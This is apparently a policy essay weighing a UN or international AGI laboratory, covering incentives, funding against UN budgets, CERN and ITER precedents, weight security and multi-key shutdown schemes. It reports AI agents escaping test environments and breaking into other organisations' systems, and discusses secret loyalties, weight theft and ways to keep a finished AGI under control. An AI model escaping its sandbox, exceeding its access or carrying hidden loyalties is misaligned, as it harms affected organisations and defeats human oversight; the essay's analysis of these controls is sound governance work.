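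Delangue worried most that powerful AI would be shared unequally. Attackers might have better systems than defenders, and a few companies or countries might have far better ones than everyone else. He wanted to spread the technology through open-source AI, whereas a UN laboratory would concentrate it. Open-source AI would let a Kenyan company study and adapt a model without asking anyone's permission. It would also let anyone else do so, and nobody can recall a dangerous model's weights once people have downloaded them.

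*Professor Yoshua Bengio's speech at the UN Security Council* came closest to the moral argument for UN control. Bengio said that a small group in a handful of countries was making decisions about AI, and that "decisions that affect us all should be made by us all". But he wanted licensing like that for medicine, aviation and nuclear energy, with developers required to show independent experts that a system was safe. Any project whose developers could not do this would end. He did not call for a UN laboratory.

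The British and French ministers supported international rules. The British foreign secretary, Ed Miliband, said preventing disasters could not be left to technology companies alone, and that even their leaders now admitted this. Britain would put AI at the centre of its 2027 presidency of the G20 group of large economies, according to Hürriyet Daily News. The French foreign minister, Jean-Noël Barrot, compared the moment to the start of the atomic age and said countries had to regulate AI to get the best from it and avoid the worst.

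### Why companies ask for rules and keep the laboratory

Some people suspect the companies' warnings are a marketing stunt, and Bengio told the Council he understood their distrust. But a company that sincerely fears a catastrophe could still prefer rules to handing over AGI development, because common safety tests would also apply to its competitors and the company would keep its staff, model weights and income.

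If common standards cut the risk by 4 percentage points and lowered the developer's chance of winning only from 60 to 58 per cent, the formula implies that a joint project would have to cut the risk by more than 9.6 points, rather than 6, to be the better choice, with the other illustrative numbers unchanged. Better ordinary regulation therefore weakens the safety case for a joint project. Supporters of UN control would need to rely more on fairness, which persuades companies less.

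A company also bears only a small part of the loss from a disaster, because its shareholders can lose no more than their investment. If the loss to the company were 100 instead of 500, it would need the joint project to cut the risk by more than 30 points. Bengio's proposal for compulsory liability insurance would increase the company's share of the loss by making it pay in advance for some of the harm it might cause. Insurance would help least with the worst disasters, because insurers could price the risk of a damaged power grid but could not compensate anybody after human extinction.

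The companies say they are trapped in a race and would slow down if they could. Bengio answers, "They can." He is right that each company chooses what to train, but one company's choice may achieve little. Suppose five companies each contribute 2 percentage points to a 10 per cent risk. If only one handed over its work, the risk would fall by 2 points, too little to justify the sacrifice under the original assumptions. If all five did, it would fall by 10 points, which would be enough.

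The five companies therefore need a way to act together, such as Brundage's plan for pledges that take effect only if enough others join. But Bengio told the Council not to count on the companies to slow down voluntarily. A government could also compel them. Most of the leading companies are American, so one American law could stop most of the race without a treaty, though it would not bind DeepSeek.

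OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have begun to cooperate on a smaller scale by working on a joint standards body, according to The Korea Times' *'We're losing control,' says AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio* (2026). The body might agree on tests that an international agency could later adopt. It would also give the companies a large say in how others judge them. Bengio wants to avoid this by making the science independent of the companies.

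### The US–China arrangement on AI incidents

AI incidents are one area where the United States and China have found they can cooperate. Before Trump received Xi at the White House on 24 September, they discussed a system for notifying each other of AI incidents serious enough to affect national security, according to Arab News. At the meeting, Xi said both countries had a responsibility to keep AI under human control, and Trump promised important discussions on the subject. By 8 October, the Center on International Cooperation was calling the result "a narrow US–China deal on AI incidents".

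Notification is attractive because it barely affects either side's chance of winning. Neither government has to reveal how its models work or accept a limit on training. Yet an early warning could prevent a dangerous mistake. If AI agents escaped from an American company's test and attacked a Chinese power company, Beijing might think the American government had ordered the attack. A quick message explaining what had happened would give Chinese leaders a reason to wait before retaliating.

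The Cold War offers a good precedent for rivals sharing warnings while still competing. In 1971 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to notify each other immediately of any accident that might detonate a nuclear weapon and risk starting a war. They signed their first treaty limiting nuclear arms the following year, but the accident agreement did not cause it; they had been negotiating the treaty since 1969.

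An AI arrangement between Washington and Beijing could start something similar if the two governments agreed on what counts as an incident and had technical staff share their findings afterwards. It does not bring them much closer to a joint laboratory, because a government can report an escaped agent without handing over the model behind it. Other countries would also have to rely on the two governments to pass on the warnings.

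### Would a shared scare change the calculation?

A frightening accident could change both governments' minds by raising their estimate of the risk. The summer of 2026 was a mild test of this idea. Stanciuc reports that in July, OpenAI agents escaped their test environments during an internal evaluation and broke into Hugging Face's systems, where they carried out about 17,600 actions over five days. OpenAI's agents had also been involved in an attack on RubyGems, a software library service, in May. Anthropic reported four cases in which its models had reached other organisations' systems during similar tests.

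These incidents changed what diplomats discussed. According to the Center on International Cooperation, 128 of the 194 statements in the General Assembly's September debate mentioned AI, whereas only five delegations had mentioned it four years earlier. The Council held its first meeting on the subject, and the two leading countries agreed to share warnings. But no leading country or company offered to give up development, and Trump rejected global control that same week.

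A worse accident might do more to persuade governments to accept a joint project, but they would also have to believe that the project would be safer. An accident at a company does not show that a UN laboratory would avoid the next one. Governments might instead put their own companies under military control or buy more AI to defend themselves. Delangue told the Council that Hugging Face had defended itself with AI, including a Chinese model that was less restricted than comparable American tools.

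The effect of an accident would also depend on whom people blamed. If it plainly threatened both the United States and China, each might see uncontrolled AI as a common enemy. But if Chinese officials thought an escaped American AI agent was a deliberate attack, the same accident could speed up the race. Even after the shock of Hiroshima, the Soviet Union rejected the Baruch Plan in 1946. Supporters of a joint project should therefore not wait for a disaster to persuade everyone.

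### Pressure from other countries

The rest of the world could also try to make developing AGI alone less profitable. Anthony Aguirre leads the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns against extreme risks from AI. In *Statement*, Aguirre (2026) urged every country to license AI companies, hold executives criminally liable for serious harm and halt work on AI that improves itself. He also urged countries to exclude from their markets any company that cannot meet basic safety requirements. Aguirre wants exclusion to enforce national safety rules, but a group of countries could also use it to push companies towards a joint project.

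Suppose countries that provide 30 per cent of the gain from going alone would refuse to deal with anyone outside the joint project. V would fall from 100 to 70, and the cut in risk needed to persuade the leading country to join would fall from 6 percentage points to 2.4. If those countries provided half of the gain, the leading country would join even for a tiny improvement in safety. A large bloc could therefore influence the leading country's decision even without any votes in Washington or Beijing.

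However, this would reduce only the gains that depend on foreign customers. A government that wants AGI to design weapons or automate its own economy would still get most of what it wanted. The bloc would also have to exclude both American and Chinese companies, or its members would switch from one country's models to the other's. Its hospitals and businesses would then have to use weaker AI, and the United States could retaliate with tariffs.

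A leading country would find a shortage of chip-making machines harder to ignore than a lost market. The only company that makes the most advanced machines is in the Netherlands, which signed the September 2026 call for control of frontier AI. But existing factories and data centres would keep running for years after the company stopped deliveries, so the pressure would come too late if AGI arrived before then. The Dutch government would also be taking a large risk for everyone else's benefit, so it would first need firm promises of support from its partners.

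A bloc is most likely to hold together if its demands are modest. Many countries might require common safety tests or incident reports, which the companies say they want anyway, as a condition of market access. Far fewer would give up American and Chinese AI for a seat in a laboratory that does not yet exist.

### A start by willing countries

Governments that want a public alternative can begin without the leading countries. In September 2026 Canada and Germany together awarded C$300 million, about US$216 million, to LawZero, a non-profit that Bengio founded in 2025 to build advanced AI designed to be trustworthy and safe. The award shows that two governments can agree to support the same AI laboratory without waiting for the UN, although LawZero is not an intergovernmental project.

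A small laboratory like LawZero barely affects the American chance of winning, so it will not frighten the United States into joining an international project. It could have more influence by showing that a safer design works. That would lower the estimate of r₁, which under the formula is the one thing the leading countries need from a joint project. But if LawZero published the design, companies could adopt it, and everyone would be safer even though no one had handed over AGI development.

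Groups of willing countries could also divide the world further. China is leading one early group, the World AI Cooperation Organization, and many of the countries that work with Canada and Germany are American allies. If each group developed its own tests and definitions, inspectors would find it harder to compare an American model with a Chinese one. Countries could reduce this risk by joining both groups and insisting that they use the same definition of an AI incident, which Bengio also asked for.

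This is still the best of the three options, because these governments can act now and their work would be useful whatever the United States and China decide. They could train inspectors, test verification equipment in their own data centres and write a treaty that the leading countries could join later. The treaty should specify what share of the votes and income each leading country would get. If a serious accident persuaded the American and Chinese governments to cooperate, they might have only a few months before the fear wore off, and they could easily spend all that time negotiating these shares.

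## Paying for the project, staffing it and keeping it secure

Even if governments agreed on each country's share of the votes and income, they would still need a laboratory. They would have to get the chips, electricity, data centres, researchers and security for it from whoever has them now.

| Need | Who holds it now | How an international project might get it |
|---|---|---|
| Chips | Nvidia and Google design many of the best ones, and TSMC makes them in Taiwan with machines from the Dutch company ASML | Large advance orders, and American export licences for some sites |
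| Electricity | Power companies, subject to national and local permits | Host governments order new power plants and speed up permits |
| Data centres | Mainly Amazon, Microsoft, Alphabet and Meta | Rent them, build new ones or ask members to supply them |
| Researchers | A few companies, mostly American and Chinese | Hire them, or hire their employers |
| Protection against theft | The companies and the intelligence services of powerful states | Help from members' intelligence services, any of which might also want to steal the model |

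Governments have some advantages in acquiring computing power. Forethought suggests they could promise to buy a very large number of chips at a future date, which would give Nvidia and TSMC the confidence to expand. They could also waive environmental and zoning rules that delay power plants and data centres.

Recruiting enough researchers would be difficult. Forethought expects some of the best American researchers to be reluctant to work for a US government project, and foreign researchers to become nervous about helping to build an AGI that the United States alone would control. An international project might attract both groups, though nobody has tested this. A UN laboratory would have to follow Article 101 of the UN Charter, under which competence comes first but staff should also be recruited from as many countries as possible. It would also have to pay far more than the UN's civil-service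 salaries, because AI companies pay their leading researchers millions of dollars a year.

### The UN's budget and the companies' budgets

Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and Alphabet spent $207 billion on capital investments in the third quarter of 2026, and their total for the year could reach $740 billion, according to Financial Times figures in Finance.ua's *Техногиганты потеряли $900 млрд капитализации из-за ИИ*. Most of the money went on chips and data centers. Amazon alone forecast $220 billion for the year, NDTV Profit's *Amazon, Microsoft Double Down On AI Spending, Easing Chip Sector Concerns* reported in July.

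The UN's regular budget for 2026 is $3.45 billion (Hindustan Times, *At United Nations, people were fetching shawls*). In October an Indian delegate complained that members still owed $1.46 billion in regular dues and that one state owed over 90 per cent of it (Business Standard, *India flags high unpaid UN dues, raises concern over 2026 liquidity crunch*, 2026). The delegate did not name the state, but the United States owes more than $4 billion to the regular and peacekeeping budgets combined.

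The table converts other currencies at $1.15 to the euro and $1.25 to the Swiss franc. The last column shows the four companies' $740 billion divided by each amount.

| | Amount | US dollars (billions) | How many times the companies' spending would cover it |
|---|---|---|---|
| UN regular budget, 2026 | $3.45 billion | 3.45 | 214 |
| Unpaid regular UN dues, October 2026 | $1.46 billion | 1.46 | 507 |
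| IAEA regular budget, one year | A little over €0.4 billion | About 0.5 | About 1,500 |
| CERN members' contributions, 2026 | CHF 1.23 billion | 1.5 | 480 |
| ITER, total construction cost | €23–27 billion | 26–31 | 24–28 |

The ITER figure is the least certain. The fusion project gives no official total because its members price their contributions differently, as Physics Today's *ITER disputes DOE's cost estimate of fusion project* explains. Physics Today's *ITER costs are pinned down with caveats* gives an older estimate of €18–22 billion to reach first operation, and the range in the table adds about €5 billion for the overrun that ITER announced in 2024. The true figure could be much higher. The same article mentions €44 billion if every member's costs were as high as the American ones, though the ITER document it cites calls that number "highly inaccurate".

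The four companies spend as much as the UN's annual regular budget in less than two days. An AGI project would not need all $740 billion, since much of the equipment is used to serve customers rather than to train new models. But if the General Assembly charged its members for a programme of that size on the usual scale, the United States would owe 22 per cent, or $163 billion a year. Tuvalu, at the minimum rate of 0.001 per cent, would owe $7.4 million, roughly a tenth of its economy.

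The UN also struggles to collect what it is owed. Unpaid regular dues reached a record $1.57 billion at the end of 2025, and Secretary-General Guterres warned that the organisation could run out of cash by July (United Nations, *Amid Record UN Cash-Flow Challenges, Budget Committee Begins Resumed Session*, 2026). The shortage was made worse by a rule that required the UN to credit members with unspent money, including money they had never paid in. The General Assembly overhauled that rule on 30 June (Global Issues, *UN scraps rule forcing it to repay money it never received*, 2026). The Secretariat has cut 3,116 posts, and Guterres has proposed a slightly smaller budget for 2027 (allAfrica, *'Need for UN Has Never Been Greater,' UN Chief Says*, 2026).

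When members pay their dues late, an office can delay hiring, but a laboratory may lose its place in the queue for chips. The laboratory's largest contributor could stop the work by paying late, which would give it an unofficial veto. The founders should collect several years' contributions before the laboratory opens and hold them in an account that no single member can freeze.

### Building a laboratory or taking over existing ones

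Setting up a new laboratory is legally simple. The members sign a treaty, find a site and hire people, and nobody has to give up a company. *Building CERN for AI* (Petropoulos, Pataki and colleagues, 2025) estimates that a European laboratory of this kind would need €30–35 billion over its first three years. It acknowledges that European AI projects have consistently run short of computing power, funding and concentrated talent.

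That works out at €10–12 billion a year, less than 2 per cent of what the four companies are spending. A new laboratory with that budget might still make discoveries about safety, but it would be unlikely to reach AGI first. Petropoulos and colleagues argued that the richest developer would not necessarily win, since the Chinese company DeepSeek had done well with comparatively few resources. This was a reasonable hope in January 2025, when Microsoft planned to spend $80 billion in a year, but Microsoft now spends more than half that in a quarter.

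Taking over the leading companies would give the project their models, staff and computers immediately, but an international body has no power to seize a company, so the company's own government would have to do it. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) considers how the United States might take control of companies without formally nationalising them. The Defense Production Act lets the president compel companies to accept contracts that promote the national defence, and control the supply of materials they need. The government could in effect ban frontier training outside its own project by claiming most of the available compute.

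Hastings-Woodhouse notes that lawyers disagree about whether the Act could be applied this broadly without the approval of Congress or the courts. An international project would require an even broader reading, because the president would need to argue that giving other countries votes over American AI promotes American defence. Google DeepMind would be a separate difficulty because it is based in London.

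Seizing AI companies outright would also be extremely expensive. The US Constitution requires fair compensation for private property, and the companies' value changes so fast that the parties might never agree on a valuation date. Microsoft's market value rose by $450 billion on a single day in July 2026, which is 130 times the UN's regular budget. The new owner also couldn't compel the researchers to stay. When OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman in November 2023, nearly all of its roughly 770 employees threatened to leave, and the board reinstated him within days.

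Forethought prefers that the project hire one or more existing companies as contractors. The project would fund training runs perhaps three or ten times larger than the companies would otherwise attempt, which would make the contract attractive and give the project a lead. However, Forethought expects the largest run to cost $1 trillion by the end of the decade even without the project. That is 290 times the UN's annual regular budget, and a run ten times larger would cost $10 trillion. Forethought doubts that governments would easily agree to spend such sums.

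Contracting a private AI company is still the most realistic choice, because the project would start near the frontier and the company's shareholders would keep their stakes. The contract would have to give the project ownership of the model weights. It would also have to forbid the company to train a rival model with what it learned, since the members would otherwise be funding the company's next product.

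### How CERN and ITER pool resources

CERN's member states pay mostly in cash, in proportion to their national income. In 2026 Germany pays 20.4 per cent, France 13.0 per cent and Estonia 0.17 per cent, according to CERN. Most of the money supports one site on the French-Swiss border, where a single management decides what to build.

CERN's largest machine, the Large Hadron Collider, was late but did what its designers promised. CERN's council approved it in 1994 and later aimed to finish it in 2005. The first beam circulated in September 2008, but an electrical fault damaged the machine nine days later, and repairs took more than a year. In 2012 physicists used it to discover the Higgs boson, the particle they had mainly built it to find.

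ITER's members are China, the European Union, India, Japan, South Korea, Russia and the United States, which compete with one another in most other areas. Europe covers about 45.5 per cent of the construction cost and the others about 9.1 per cent each, according to ITER's *FAQs*. They contribute nine-tenths of this as finished parts and buildings rather than money. About 140 agreements specify who makes what. ITER credits members for each part in its own unit of account, so a member gets no extra credit if its factories charge more.

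Each member also places its orders through a separate agency with its own staff and budget, and every member receives all the scientific results, according to ITER. The members wanted to make the most important parts themselves so that their own industries would learn how to build fusion reactors. This gives them a stake in the project even when they quarrel. Russia shipped one of the reactor's giant magnets eight months after its full-scale invasion of Ukraine, whereas CERN ended its cooperation agreement with Russia in 2024.

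### Why ITER is late

The first cost estimate for ITER, based on a 2001 design, was €5 billion. It left out some labour costs and any allowance for unexpected expenses. Steel then doubled in price and concrete tripled. ITER also attributes part of the cost increase to its growth from four members to seven, which created more places where one member's part had to fit another's.

In 2016 ITER planned to start its machine in 2025 and run it on its full fuel, deuterium and tritium, in 2035. ITER's *Press Conference Summary* (2024) gives new dates of 2034 and 2039, a delay of nine years for the start and four for the full-fuel experiments. Newspapers reported the nine-year figure, which exaggerates the loss because the 2025 test would have been brief and of little scientific value, while the 2034 start will use a much more complete machine.

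The ITER fusion project was delayed because the pandemic closed factories, some planning was too optimistic, and key components arrived with faults that took a long time to repair. The French nuclear regulator also stopped part of the construction, according to Science|Business' *ITER fusion project confirms more delays and €5B cost overrun* (2024). Science|Business' *Changes in the scope and milestones for ITER* reports that the new schedule could add €4.2 billion to the contributions of the EU and its partners.

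In a presentation, ITER's director-general, Pietro Barabaschi (2026, *ITER*), lists "organizational complexity and political compromises" among the main reasons for the project's cost, and recommends that a future project avoid "problematic sharing of deliveries". For example, the reactor's vacuum chamber consists of nine steel sectors that must fit together to within millimetres, and South Korea made four of them while Europe made five.

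Better management has helped ITER, which reorganised its assembly contracts in 2023. By July 2026 workers had installed six of the reactor's nine sectors, almost half a year ahead of the new schedule, according to Channel 24's *Ключову деталь термоядерного реактора ITER збирали 16 років, але тепер вона прибула*. The last of the nine had taken 16 years to make.

### What a secret and fast project could not copy

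CERN's founding convention rules out military work and requires it to publish its results. An AGI project could not follow either rule, because its results would have military uses whatever its members intended, and publishing the weights would give everyone the model. Sharing everything with every member, as ITER does, would be nearly as bad, because thieves could steal the weights from any member that held a copy.

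ITER's division of labour would also fail, because engineers cannot train one-seventh of a model in each of seven countries under separate managers and then combine the parts. Members could supply data centres and power plants in kind, but they could not spend years negotiating 140 agreements about them, since chips become outdated within a few years.

CERN's model would transfer much better to a UN AGI project. Its member states contribute cash, in shares based on national income, and a single management runs the organization. But its Large Hadron Collider took 14 years from approval to first beam, while AI companies often release new models several times a year.

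### How far AI would move during the negotiations

METR, a non-profit organisation that tests AI models, measures progress by the length of the tasks that a model can complete half the time. It defines length by how long a skilled person would need. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (November 2026), METR reported that this length was doubling about every 3.6 months on its mainly software tasks. The growth over a negotiation is therefore

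Growth = 2^(months ÷ 3.6)

The table applies the formula to three lengths of negotiation. Its last column shows the growth if progress were only half as fast.

| Negotiation | Months | Doublings | Growth in task length | Growth at half the pace |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| An emergency agreement | 6 | 1.7 | 3 times | 1.8 times |
| A two-year treaty negotiation | 24 | 6.7 | 100 times | 10 times |
| From Eisenhower's speech in 1953 to the IAEA's Statute taking effect | 43 | 11.9 | 3,900 times | 63 times |

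The first Intelsat agreement took about two years, which is not slow for a treaty. On METR's newer, harder tests, public models can now manage tasks that take people up to 27 hours. If that length grew a hundredfold in two years, it would reach about 2,700 hours, or well over a year of full-time work. If it kept growing at that rate for as long as it took to create the IAEA, it would exceed 50 years of work.

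These numbers hold only if the trend continues unchanged. Developers could run short of chips, electricity or money, or AI could speed up its own development and shorten the doubling time. The measure also covers mostly software, and a model that succeeds half the time on a long task may not be reliable enough to do the job alone. As METR's title suggests, measurement is becoming harder, and forecasts about tasks that take a person 50 years are difficult to check.

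Even at half the pace, the negotiators would still face the same problem, because a tenfold change in two years could make any list of dangerous capabilities obsolete before anyone ratified it. They should name a body to set and update the technical limits.

### Staff from rival states and weights that anyone could copy

An international project would invite people from competing countries to work near a model whose weights fit on a few portable drives. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, takes up a terabyte. A thief with an ordinary one-gigabit-per-second connection could send it abroad in a little over two hours.

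Multinational projects have lost secrets this way before. In the 1970s Britain, West Germany and the Netherlands developed uranium-enrichment centrifuges through a joint company, Urenco. Abdul Qadeer Khan, a Pakistani engineer at one of its Dutch subcontractors, had access to the designs because he was helping to translate them. He took what he had learned to Pakistan in 1975, and it became the basis of the country's enrichment programme. Khan still had to spend years building the centrifuges, whereas someone who stole model weights would need only chips to run them.

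National companies are not safe either. Hastings-Woodhouse cites a report by the research organisation RAND, which found that without government help, companies may be unable to stop determined states from stealing model weights. A purely American project could turn to American intelligence services for that help. A project that included both the United States and China would have to seek it from the two governments most able to steal its weights, and neither would want to show the other how its defences worked.

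The proposed remedies all limit what one person or country can reach:

- The project employs its most sensitive teams directly and at secure sites, as Petropoulos and colleagues recommend, instead of sending the work to outside institutions.
- Most staff test the model through a restricted interface and never handle the weights.
- Several people from different countries must approve any access to the weights, and every attempt leaves a record.
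- The project encrypts the weights and gives each founding member one part. Under Forethought's plan, two-thirds of the founders would have to agree before anyone could decrypt them.
- Equipment limits how fast data can leave the building. At one megabit per second, stealing the terabyte would take about three months.

None of these measures is enough alone. Splitting the encrypted weights protects a stored copy, but the complete weights must be in the chips' memory whenever the model runs. A strict limit on outgoing data suits a research laboratory much better than a service for millions of users. Researchers also know the training methods, so a member that withdrew could recall its researchers and start again with much of the project's knowledge.

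Forethought accepts that more participants could make security harder, but also thinks a single developer would find it easier to protect its model weights. The second effect could be larger. Suppose five companies each have a 10 per cent chance of having their weights stolen in a given year, independently of one another. The chance of at least one theft is then 41 per cent. A joint project that replaced all five could be three or four times as likely as any one company to have its weights stolen and still reduce the overall chance of a theft, although the thief might get a more powerful model. If the five companies kept operating, the joint project would add a sixth target.

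### Could the project afford to be slow?

Supporters of an international project want to end the race that a slow project would lose. If the leading developers stopped training frontier models outside the project, nobody could overtake it while its members argued about contracts. Forethought considers this freedom to slow down one of the main benefits of a monopoly, since even a pause of a few months could be extremely valuable while AI was rapidly improving AI.

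This is a good answer once the limits on other developers are in force, but not during the negotiation, when companies are still free to train and have a strong incentive to hurry before the rules take effect. The limits therefore have to come first, as the national bans do in the MAGIC plan. The United States and China could agree within months on a temporary cap on the largest training runs, let inspectors count chips in the biggest data centres, and spend the next few years negotiating the terms of the laboratory. The cap would need a fixed end date, or the country that was ahead when it began could keep its lead by stalling the talks.

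A slower AGI project would be safer only if it deliberately used the extra months to test its model and study how to control it. ITER's engineers spent years repairing faulty parts, which taught them little about whether fusion would work. An AGI project's budget should therefore pay for testing and control research even when a data centre is late.

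## Controlling the finished system and sharing its benefits

Suppose the project finishes an AGI that passes its tests, and its founding treaty gives every region a seat and names who may give the system orders. In practice, only people with access to a running copy can give it orders, and they may not be the people named in the treaty.

Governments control an ordinary international organisation mainly through what it needs from them. They can pay late, recall their experts or refuse to host its offices. An AGI project might soon need much less from them, because it could fund itself by selling services and replace their experts with copies of the AGI. The members would still vote, but the project would lose very little by ignoring their votes, and it could become the de facto world government that Forethought warns about.

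Someone could also seize control of the system. The host state could send police or soldiers into the data centre. The project's managers might train the AGI to secretly obey them, which Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024) calls a secret loyalty.

### Splitting the compute and the weights

Forethought would put half of the project's compute in the United States and half in the other founding countries, so that the main host could not seize all of it at once. Bostrom makes a similar point about companies, arguing that a government has less reason to seize assets at home if it cannot reach the ones abroad. But each additional site with a working copy of the system gives another government a chance to seize it and thieves another place to steal it.

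Spreading out the training would also conflict with good security. The *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026) would require each group of computers that can read the weights to be inside one building, with no direct network link to any other such group. Large transfers would go on encrypted drives. Members could store finished copies in several countries, but they would probably have to train the model in one place, and that host would have the first complete copy.

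The members could split the model itself. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* describes an arrangement in which one data centre holds some of the weights and another holds the rest, so the model works only if both take part. A country could do most of the computing itself while an internationally monitored centre handled one crucial layer. The country could not use the model alone, but it might be able to retrain the missing layer. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024) notes that researchers have done little work on splitting models for this purpose, including on how much computing it would take to rebuild the model from one part.

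Cryptography offers a stronger way to split control, by having the parties compute on encrypted weights that none of them can read. The same paper estimated that this would be about 100 times slower, so a day's work would take more than three months.

Secure chips might do the job faster by decrypting the weights only inside protected hardware. For *AI Security Priorities* (2026), Gekker, Steratore and colleagues asked more than 20 industry leaders, officials and other experts what AI security most needed. Protecting models while they run ranked fourth in importance, and a tamper-proof module for storing weights ranked eighth. Both were listed as work still to do, so a treaty signed today could not rely on them.

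### Requiring several governments to agree

A simple kill switch sends a data centre a signal to stop, which a host can block by cutting a cable. Under Bostrom's key scheme, cutting the cable would stop the machines, because they run only while enough keyholders keep sending signed messages.

If M countries each hold a key and the data centre needs messages from N of them to keep running, any M − N + 1 countries can stop it by withholding their messages. A host that has seized the building needs N − 1 other countries to help keep it running. The table assumes nine founders with one key each, including the host.

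| Messages needed | Refusals that stop the data centre | Partners the host needs after a seizure |
|---|---|---|
| 9 | 1 | 8 |
| 6 | 4 | 5 |
| 4 | 6 | 3 |
| 1 | 9 | 0 |

Bostrom's example, in which any two-thirds of the keyholders can halt the system, matches the third row. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025), a report on chips that enforce rules, suggests something like the last row. The chips would need a licence from only one of several major states, so no single government could switch off anyone else's chips. That protects members from a bullying partner, but not from a host that seizes the data centre.

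Requiring messages from six of the nine founders to run the system would be a sensible compromise for an AGI project. The host and a few allies could not run it alone, and no single member could stop it. But six founders could still agree to use the AGI against the other three, or against everyone outside the project.

The report on rule-enforcing chips also describes the risk that a state finds a flaw that frees its own chips from the rules, then refuses to sign the update that would repair it. Drafters could require fewer governments to approve a repair than to change the rules, but somebody would have to check that the repair did not contain a back door.

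### Published rules, auditors and courts

Under Forethought's draft treaty, members set limits on the AGI's values. Those limits should stop it from being loyal to one country or person. If the project published its rules, outsiders could compare them with the system's behavior, so nobody could openly order it to serve one government. A secret loyalty would be harder to rule out, because the rules describe what the developers intended and no test can yet prove that a model will follow them in every situation.

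Auditors would look for such a loyalty. An international project could also use the checks that Hastings-Woodhouse designed for an American one. A board of technical experts would have legal power to refuse a training run. One team would estimate the risk of catastrophe and a separate team would manage it, so that nobody assessed their own work. An engineer who disagreed with a safety decision could contest it anonymously through a representative.

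She would also copy CRITIC, an American system for urgent intelligence. In its first year, CRITIC cut the time such reports took to reach the White House from nine and a half hours to less than one. It sent each message to all its recipients at once. That matters even more when several governments are involved, because a director who warned the host government first would give it a head start. These checks make it harder for managers to hide a dangerous system, but they don't help much if the managers are caught and carry on anyway.

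A court could settle good-faith disputes, such as whether a country had broken the rules and should lose its benefits, but it could not make a great power obey. In 1986 the International Court of Justice ruled against the United States for mining Nicaragua's harbours and supporting rebels there. The United States then vetoed a Security Council resolution calling on it to comply.

### An end date or a renewal conference

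Forethought wants its arrangement to be temporary because governments could design a better one later with the help of AGI. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) examines how a cap on training compute should end, and much of its analysis also applies to a joint project. The simplest method is to set a fixed end date, followed by a conference at which the members vote on an extension. Everyone can tell when the date has arrived, and there are precedents, such as the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which ran for 25 years before its members made it permanent in 1995.

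A fixed date prevents a temporary arrangement from becoming permanent through neglect. But Finke warns that lobbyists would concentrate on the conference, and that developers who expected the limits to lapse would spend the preceding months preparing to race. He recommends setting up a new organisation at the start to work out the conditions for safe development before the period ends.

A project strong enough to ignore its members could also ignore the deadline. The drafters could help enforce it by making the keys expire, so that the data centres would stop unless enough governments signed new keys. But hospitals and power grids might depend on the AGI by then, and members who liked the existing terms could hold out until others voted for those terms out of fear of a shutdown. It would be better to let existing services continue after the deadline and stop only new training and new uses.

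### If the host state seizes the data centre

Suppose the United States hosts half the compute, the data centres need six messages a day, and the president sends in soldiers a week after the AGI is finished.

1. In the first hour, the soldiers take control of the buildings and the staff. The stored copy of the model is encrypted and needs six founders to unlock it. The running copy is in the chips' memory, ready to use.
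2. During the first day, the other eight founders stop sending messages. The machines will shut down at the next deadline, which could be almost 24 hours away. Engineers working for the government have until then to get the weights out of the chips. A shorter deadline would give them less time, but an ordinary network fault could then shut down the system.
3. If the engineers fail, the government has an idle building and a file it cannot read. If they succeed, it no longer needs the building, because it can run the model on other American computers, where the project's kill switches would not work.
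4. Over the following months, the other founders can run their own copies, stop selling chip-making machines to the United States and go to court. Two blocs now have the same AGI, and the race that the project was supposed to end has started again.

The result depends mainly on whether the engineers can extract the weights during the first day. The members should therefore not train the model until they have chips that can resist a team with soldiers, time and tools. If nobody can make such chips, the members should say so in the treaty and assume that the host can take the model.

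They could also choose a host with few chips of its own, which could run far fewer copies of the system if it stole the weights. Hausenloy and colleagues suggest somewhere like Singapore, which has good relations with both the United States and China. But a small state would find it harder to defend the building against a large one, and the United States would have less reason to join. Forethought would put half the compute in the United States, partly to make its plan attractive to Washington.

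### One project or several?

All of these safeguards matter more if the project has no competitors. The main argument for a monopoly is still that a developer with no close rival can slow down without being overtaken. Each additional project also increases the chance that somebody builds a system nobody can control.

The argument against a monopoly is that rivals have the expertise to notice a hidden loyalty or a faked safety test, and a commercial reason to expose it. They also compete to sell good systems cheaply, which gives everybody else some power. Forethought considers a single project's internal checks less robust than competition, because a project that drops its checks does not go out of business. In a 2024 note, it guessed very tentatively that merging Western AGI development would do more harm than good.

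The forum post *AI centralization and the One Ring* argues that it is morally bad for one organisation to have overwhelming power, even if it treats people kindly, because everyone else then lives as it permits. The post argues that an international coalition would be better than a company or a single country, but that its legitimacy would still be doubtful without the support of ordinary citizens. It also discusses a partial remedy, in which the project licenses many companies to adapt its models and sell access to them. This would spread the income and some of the influence, but the project could still withdraw the licences.

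Defenders of an international monopoly can reply that its members would watch one another. Forethought, which prefers a coalition project in its 2026 proposal, expects each government to demand checks for fear of losing power to the others. This is a good reply if the members are rivals. American and Chinese engineers on the same project would have good reason to search for each other's back doors, but nine friendly governments might be more trusting. Finding back doors would also require deep access to the model, which would make it easier to steal.

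A monopoly is therefore easiest to justify during the dangerous period when AI is rapidly improving AI, and when its members include governments that distrust one another. Outside that period, two or three supervised projects would probably be safer. They might collude, but that would require at least one of them to keep quiet about something it could profit from revealing.

### Cash, access, shares and technology

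Countries outside the project would care about what they received from it as well as who controlled it. *Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing* (Dennis, Manning et al., 2025) distinguishes between sharing money, access to finished systems and the resources for building them. Shares in the project would fall under money, but they work differently enough to list separately.

| Form | What a country would get | Main weakness |
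|---|---|---|
| Cash | A yearly payment to spend as it likes | The payer can stop paying |
| Access | Free or cheap use of the AGI | The provider can restrict it or cut it off |
| Shares | Part of the profits, perhaps with votes | There may be no profits for years |
| Technology | Chips, training methods or weights | Dangerous knowledge spreads, and the country may need help to use it |

Access to the system alone would leave many people out, because two billion have no internet connection (Gabriel and Kasirzadeh, *The Case for Globally Beneficial Technology*, 2026). Receiving the technology itself would give a country the most independence, but owners resist handing it over, as the American objections to the seabed Enterprise showed. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) describes an option between the two, in which licensed organisations in participating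 countries adapt a jointly trained model and offer it to local users.

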